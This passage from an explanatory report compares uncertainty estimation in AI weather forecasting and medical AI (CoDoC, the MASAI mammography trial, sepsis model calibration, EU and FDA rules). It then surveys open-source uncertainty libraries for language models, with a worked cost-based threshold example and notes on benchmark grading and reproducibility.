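Uncertainty estimates are much harder to check for rare events. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2020. A physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated record heat, and their errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. All three produce a single forecast without probabilities, so the study does not show how well GenCast or AIFS ENS estimates the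 probability of a record.

Longer forecasts also have fewer outcomes to learn from. The skill of a six-week forecast comes mostly from large-scale events that happen only a few times a year. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that one year of forecasts is therefore too little for a full assessment, so the developers excluded five years, 2007 to 2011, from training and used them for testing.

### Systems that pass doubtful scans to doctors

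In medicine, a system can decide clear cases and defer the rest to a clinician. CoDoC (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) does this using the scores of an existing diagnostic model. For each range of scores, it estimates from past cases whether the model or the clinicians were right more often, whereas a fixed confidence threshold ignores the clinicians' accuracy. Suppose that the model is right 99% of the time at very low scores and clinicians 98%, while at middling scores the figures are 70% and 85%. CoDoC would accept the model's decision in the first range and defer to a clinician in the second.

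In a retrospective test on British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two doctors, with the same rate of missed cancers. It also reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the test used past decisions, so it could not show how doctors would behave if they saw only the cases that were difficult for a machine.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different division of work on real patients. Software gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without the software. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the first results in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023.

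| | With AI | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 39,996 | 40,024 |
| Cancers found at screening | 244 | 203 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 861 | 817 |
| Readings by radiologists | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The software reduced the number of readings by 44%. False positives were nearly equal, at 617 and 614. Missed cancers took longer to count because many are found only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. Results published in January 2026 showed 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

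MASAI is much stronger evidence than a retrospective study, but it was a weak test of calibration because the software only had to rank the mammograms by risk. Radiologists also saw the software's scores and its marks on suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the division of work.

Other systems show their probabilities to the doctor. In a 2020 reader study by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed images of skin lesions with and without an AI's probabilities for each possible diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% with the probabilities. Deliberately wrong AI answers misled clinicians at every level of experience. The gain may have come more from seeing which diagnosis the AI rated most likely than from seeing how uncertain it was.

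In health care too, language models do not admit uncertainty by default, according to DeBonis, in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*.

### Changes between hospitals and over time

A medical model can lose its calibration when it is used at a new hospital. Suppose a complication affects 20% of patients in the training data but only 10% at the new hospital. The model's predicted risks there may be about twice as high as they should be, even if it still ranks patients correctly.

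Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals were using. They compared its scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 its developer had reported, and its calibration was poor. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

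Calibration can also drift within the same hospitals. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven kinds of model to predict kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, but their discrimination stayed stable, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the change.

### What regulators ask for

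The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need assessment by an outside body. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate level of accuracy", and their instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it. The Act also requires designs that help the people overseeing a system remain aware that they may rely on it too much. It does not explicitly require calibrated probabilities, so a manufacturer could report an accuracy of 92% without giving a probability for any individual patient.

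These duties do not yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but as adopted, it applies the duties to medical devices only from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices report performance with confidence intervals. An accuracy of 92% with an interval of 90% to 94% describes uncertainty about the average result, but every patient in the study could still have received an overconfident prediction. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so it cannot require manufacturers to provide calibrated output.

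### Feedback, stakes and standards compared

Medical predictions, unlike weather forecasts, often change the outcomes they predict. If a model predicts sepsis and early treatment prevents it, the correct prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. Outcomes can also be missing for patients whom the model classified as healthy, because doctors rarely order a biopsy after a clear scan. A hospital may therefore lack the data to check a model's calibration even after thousands of predictions.

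Correcting a model is also easier in weather forecasting than in medicine. A weather service can refit its corrections every day, while a medical device manufacturer may need regulatory approval to change its model. The FDA can approve a plan for future updates, but the manufacturer must specify what will change and how it will test the result.

Errors in weather forecasting and medicine can be fatal. A long-standing rule in weather services, which Price and colleagues trace to work from 1952, is to prepare for an event when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. If preparing for a heatwave costs a twentieth of that loss, the threshold is 5%. At that threshold, GenCast's one-day-ahead forecasts of extreme heat had 1.9 times the value of the physics-based ensemble's, on a scale from 0 for relying on past frequencies to 1 for perfect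 forecasts. The decision gates described earlier apply the same kind of threshold rule to business software. In medicine, the loss depends on the patient's condition and preferences, so a single threshold is harder to justify.

Forecasters also share data and scores. For 20 years, an international archive has let researchers compare ensembles from different weather centres, according to ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026). *Operational WeatherBench*, a public leaderboard run by the company Brightband, scores AI and physics-based forecasts every day. Medical researchers find it harder to pool results because patient records are private and hospitals define and record diseases differently.

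Weather forecasters needed realistic ensembles, which models trained on squared error could not provide, so ECMWF trained a model on a probabilistic score and put it into daily use. In the medical examples, the need to save doctors' time changed who reads a scan. CoDoC takes another model's scores as given, and MASAI used a risk ranking to distribute work. A system can save doctors' time in these ways without giving each patient a calibrated probability.

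## What open-source tools have made possible

Free Python libraries implement most of the common methods for estimating uncertainty, so developers rarely have to program them themselves. The table describes five of these libraries.

| Library | What it does | What the user needs | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Polygraph | Scores language models' answers and compares scoring methods | Text for some methods, token probabilities or activations for most | 0.5.0, still current in July 2026 |
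| UQLM | Scores language models' answers, single claims and program code | Text, or token probabilities for the fastest methods | 0.6.8, November 2026 |
| TorchUncertainty | Trains and tests classifiers, regression models and image segmentation networks | The network, and training data for most methods | 0.10.1 |
| MAPIE | Adds conformal prediction sets and intervals to a model | The model's predictions and held-out labels | 1.4.1, current in June 2026 |
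| Laplace | Applies the Laplace approximation to a trained network | The weights and training data | Last code change in April 2025, as of June 2026 |

Academic researchers maintain LM-Polygraph. In the conference tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Panov, Shelmanov and colleagues (2026) count more than forty methods in it. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a library built at the US health company CVS Health. Taquet, Blot and colleagues (2022) developed MAPIE at Quantmetry, a company in Paris, and it now belongs to a collection of add-ons for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library.

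TorchUncertainty has the broadest range of methods for classifiers, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, evidential networks and temperature scaling. TorchUncertainty's *Uncertainty quantification in PyTorch* still describes the library as being in early development. It calls the separate Laplace library for the Laplace approximation, and that library's developers caution that users "should not expect Laplace to work automatically" and need to try different settings.

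### From a raw score to a tested threshold

Suppose a company uses a commercial language model, which returns only text, to answer staff questions about expenses. A wrong answer costs 20 dollars on average, and having a colleague check an answer costs 4 dollars. The company can set up a filter in five steps:

1. Run UQLM on 1,000 real questions. It samples several responses to each question and gives the answer a score from 0 to 1, which is higher if the responses agree.
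2. Have people mark each answer right or wrong, then split the questions at random into two halves.
3. Use the first half to convert scores into probabilities. If 100 answers score between 0.7 and 0.8 and 84 of them are right, later answers in that range get a confidence of 0.84.
4. Set the threshold from the costs. By the rule for decision gates, it is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.
5. Apply the conversion and the threshold to the second half, and count the errors among the accepted answers.

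The third step is necessary because the scores are not probabilities. According to UQLM's *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, a higher score means only that an error is less likely.

Suppose 100 of the 500 answers in the second half are wrong, and the filter accepts 320 answers, 29 of them wrong. Those errors cost 580 dollars and checking the other 180 answers costs 720, for a total of 1,300. Accepting every answer would cost 2,000 dollars, and so would checking every answer, assuming colleagues always spot the errors.

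If the accepted answers have an average confidence of 0.93, about 22 of them should be wrong. The 29 actual errors are consistent with this, because the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 6% to 13%, which includes the expected 7%. The company would need more labelled answers to detect mild overconfidence.

The libraries help most with scoring. UQLM also has an example notebook for calibrating scores and can use labelled questions to find the best weights for combining them. LM-Polygraph added a calibration method in version 0.3.0, according to a copy of its change log from Safety CLI. MAPIE can control error rates with statistical guarantees in some tasks, such as assigning several labels to one input.

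| Step | What the libraries provide | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answers | Ready-made methods | A choice of method, and the computing budget |
| Label the answers | Little help | Reference answers or human judgement |
| Calibrate | Fitting procedures | Labelled answers from the intended use |
| Choose a threshold | Risk control for some tasks | The costs of errors and checks |
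| Check on new data | Standard measures such as AUROC | New labels, and a repeat when the questions or the model change |

The last step is easy to skip because the filter keeps running without it. MAPIE's 2026 roadmap includes tests of exchangeability, which could warn users when new data no longer resembles the held-out data. Version 1 of MAPIE temporarily dropped its built-in method for calculating a separate cutoff for each group, such as each age band, so users who need separate cutoffs have to program the calculation themselves.

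### A comparison that relied on a shared library

The best evidence that open-source tools speed up research is *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., May 2026), which compared 46 estimators on three models and four datasets. The study used LM-Polygraph's estimator code unchanged and would have been much harder without it. The library samples responses and calculates token probabilities once per question, then reuses them for every estimator, so differences between estimators do not come from different samples. The main computations took about 700 hours on GPUs.

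No single best method emerged. If one estimator beat another on one dataset, it beat it on a different dataset only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random rankings. The bottom of the ranking was more stable. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer's activations are from those in a reference set, was among the worst five estimators in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. A team that implemented only a few methods could not have seen either pattern.

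This study meets the first section's standard for tools, since a published result relied on a shared library. But it shows that LM-Polygraph made comparison easier, not that it produced better estimates. Agnimo and colleagues describe what such libraries contribute as "comparability rather than validity", because a comparison is only as good as how it decides which answers are right.

### Errors found by running methods again

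Two studies from 2025, one by Santilli and colleagues in April and *The Illusion of Progress* in August, showed how much the choice of grading method matters. *The Illusion of Progress* tested six detection methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, grading answers first by word overlap and then with a language model.

Perplexity, a score based on token likelihood, dropped the most. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on a set of Google searches. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%, but it removes about three quarters of the method's advantage over chance. Semantic entropy was less affected and ranked first on average for both models after the change of grader, whereas other methods had ranked first under word-overlap grading.

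These corrections depended more on downloadable models and public question sets than on open-source uncertainty libraries. Anyone could generate new answers with the same models and grade them differently.

A shared library can spread a flawed test as well as a good one. In their 2023 evaluation, LM-Polygraph's developers graded answers partly by word overlap, and Santilli and colleagues question the resulting ranking. For the later benchmark, the developers used AlignScore, a trained model that checks whether one text supports another. AlignScore was among the graders that agreed best with people in Santilli and colleagues' tests. When developers improve a shared benchmark's grader, every later user can benefit, but rankings already published don't change.

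The same code can produce different numbers from run to run. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), a statistical model of benchmark results, gave different outputs even with the random seeds of Python and PyTorch fixed, because the Laplace library drew its samples with a third random number generator, NumPy's. Fixing that seed too made repeated runs produce identical files.

Code can also differ from the paper it accompanies. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) says that this is not uncommon, and that code may contain mistakes that would invalidate a result but that readers of the paper cannot see. Agnimo and colleagues therefore took their formulas from LM-Polygraph's code instead of the original papers. They found that the score named "Maximum Sequence Probability" is the negative logarithm of that probability. This leaves the ranking of answers intact, but a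 user who assumed the score was a probability and set a threshold of 0.9 would get meaningless results. Two other scores increased with confidence in the answer, while the rest decreased.

### Downloads, stars and real use

MAPIE had 1,557 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in June 2026, according to OpenTrain, and SourcePulse's *uqlm by cvs-health* lists 1,036 for UQLM. These popularity figures are hard to interpret because people can star a project with one click, without running its code.

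Download counts reflect use a little more closely, but automated systems inflate them. According to PyPI Stats, a site that tracks Python packages, its counts may include automated builds and copies made by mirror sites. A team whose tests reinstall a library 50 times every working day adds 250 downloads a week. Counts can also be too low, because an installer that has saved a copy of a package does not download it again. This is one reason *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, a guide to the official figures, calls them "highly inaccurate".

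A library can be downloaded often even when few or no other packages depend on it. Cloudsmith's page on *bayesian-torch*, a library of Bayesian methods, shows 1,515 weekly downloads but only one dependent package, and no new release in two years. Cloudsmith's page on TorchUncertainty shows 1,045 weekly downloads and no dependent packages. TorchUncertainty's own page lists three research projects that use it, which the count can miss because research code often never becomes a package. A low count of dependent packages therefore does not prove that nobody uses a method, but it does show that releasing code is not enough to make other developers build on it.

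Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues wrote the Laplace library to get more people to use the Laplace approximation. In *Laplace Redux* (2021), they suggested that the method was less popular than ensembles partly because people wrongly believed it took a lot of computation and was hard to program. Five years later, researchers still use the library, and TorchUncertainty includes it. But by June 2026 its code had not changed for 417 days, according to OpenTrain, which warned that it might conflict with newer versions of other packages.

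There is less evidence that these tools are used in working products. LM-Polygraph's developers say that "hundreds of researchers and technology companies" have adopted it, but they do not name the companies on the page where they make this claim. They have stopped supporting their demonstration app, which showed chat users a confidence score beside each answer, but still offer the benchmark for researchers.

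UQLM has clearer links to industry. Arize's *UQLM Confidence & Hallucination Risk* explains how customers can add UQLM scores to a commercial monitoring service. Bouchard (2025), who leads UQLM's development, gave a conference talk with advice on thresholds and on handling low-confidence answers in production. Both show that companies expect demand for the scores. Neither reports how many answers a working system held back, or whether users made fewer mistakes as a result.

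### Why new libraries keep appearing

Developers of new libraries often complain about scattered code, as Hofman and colleagues did (see the first section). In 2023, *LM-Polygraph* said that research on language models had focused more on theory than on engineering. Two years later, *Lightning UQ Box* described existing code as "sparse and difficult to reuse". In December 2025, Wu, Quan and colleagues wrote in *UncertaintyZoo* that a lack of tools hindered practical use, and released another library with 29 methods.

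The papers that report a shortage of code all present software meant to fill the gap. They may still be partly right, since a library for image classifiers does not help someone who works with chat assistants. But a shortage of code cannot be the main obstacle for every user. LM-Polygraph has been available since 2023 for scoring a language model's answers, and the steps that remain difficult need labels, costs and new data from the user's own work.

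### What closed models rule out

Limited access to models is another obstacle that software cannot remove. Liu and colleagues point out that most frontier models are available only through online interfaces, which rules out methods that use a model's internals. Of the 37 methods listed in LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models*, 28 are "white-box", meaning they need more than the model's text.

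| Access | Methods that work | Where users have it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Stated confidence, agreement among samples, a second model as judge | Any model |
| Token probabilities | Sequence probability, token entropy, claim-conditioned probability | Open-weight models and services that return these probabilities |
| Activations or weights | Probes, steering, circuit analysis, the Laplace approximation | Open-weight models, or inside the laboratory that owns the model |

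Some white-box methods need only token probabilities, so LM-Polygraph can run them on commercial services that return those probabilities. When a service does not return them, the user may have to use agreement methods, which cost more. Decision models such as Jev are an exception among closed systems because they return probabilities for every option.

Outside researchers can test probes and most interpretability-based methods only on open-weight models, which limits the models covered by the evidence. Agnimo and colleagues needed token probabilities and wanted answers that people had already checked for hallucinations. Only three small models, all from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, met both conditions, and the researchers say larger and newer models might give different results.

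The observer models described in the section on probes partly solve this problem. They can detect signs that a closed model's answer is false, but not signs of doubt that exist only inside the closed model.

Laboratories can run probes on their own closed models. If they publish the code but not the activations or weights, outsiders can see how the probe works but cannot repeat the test.
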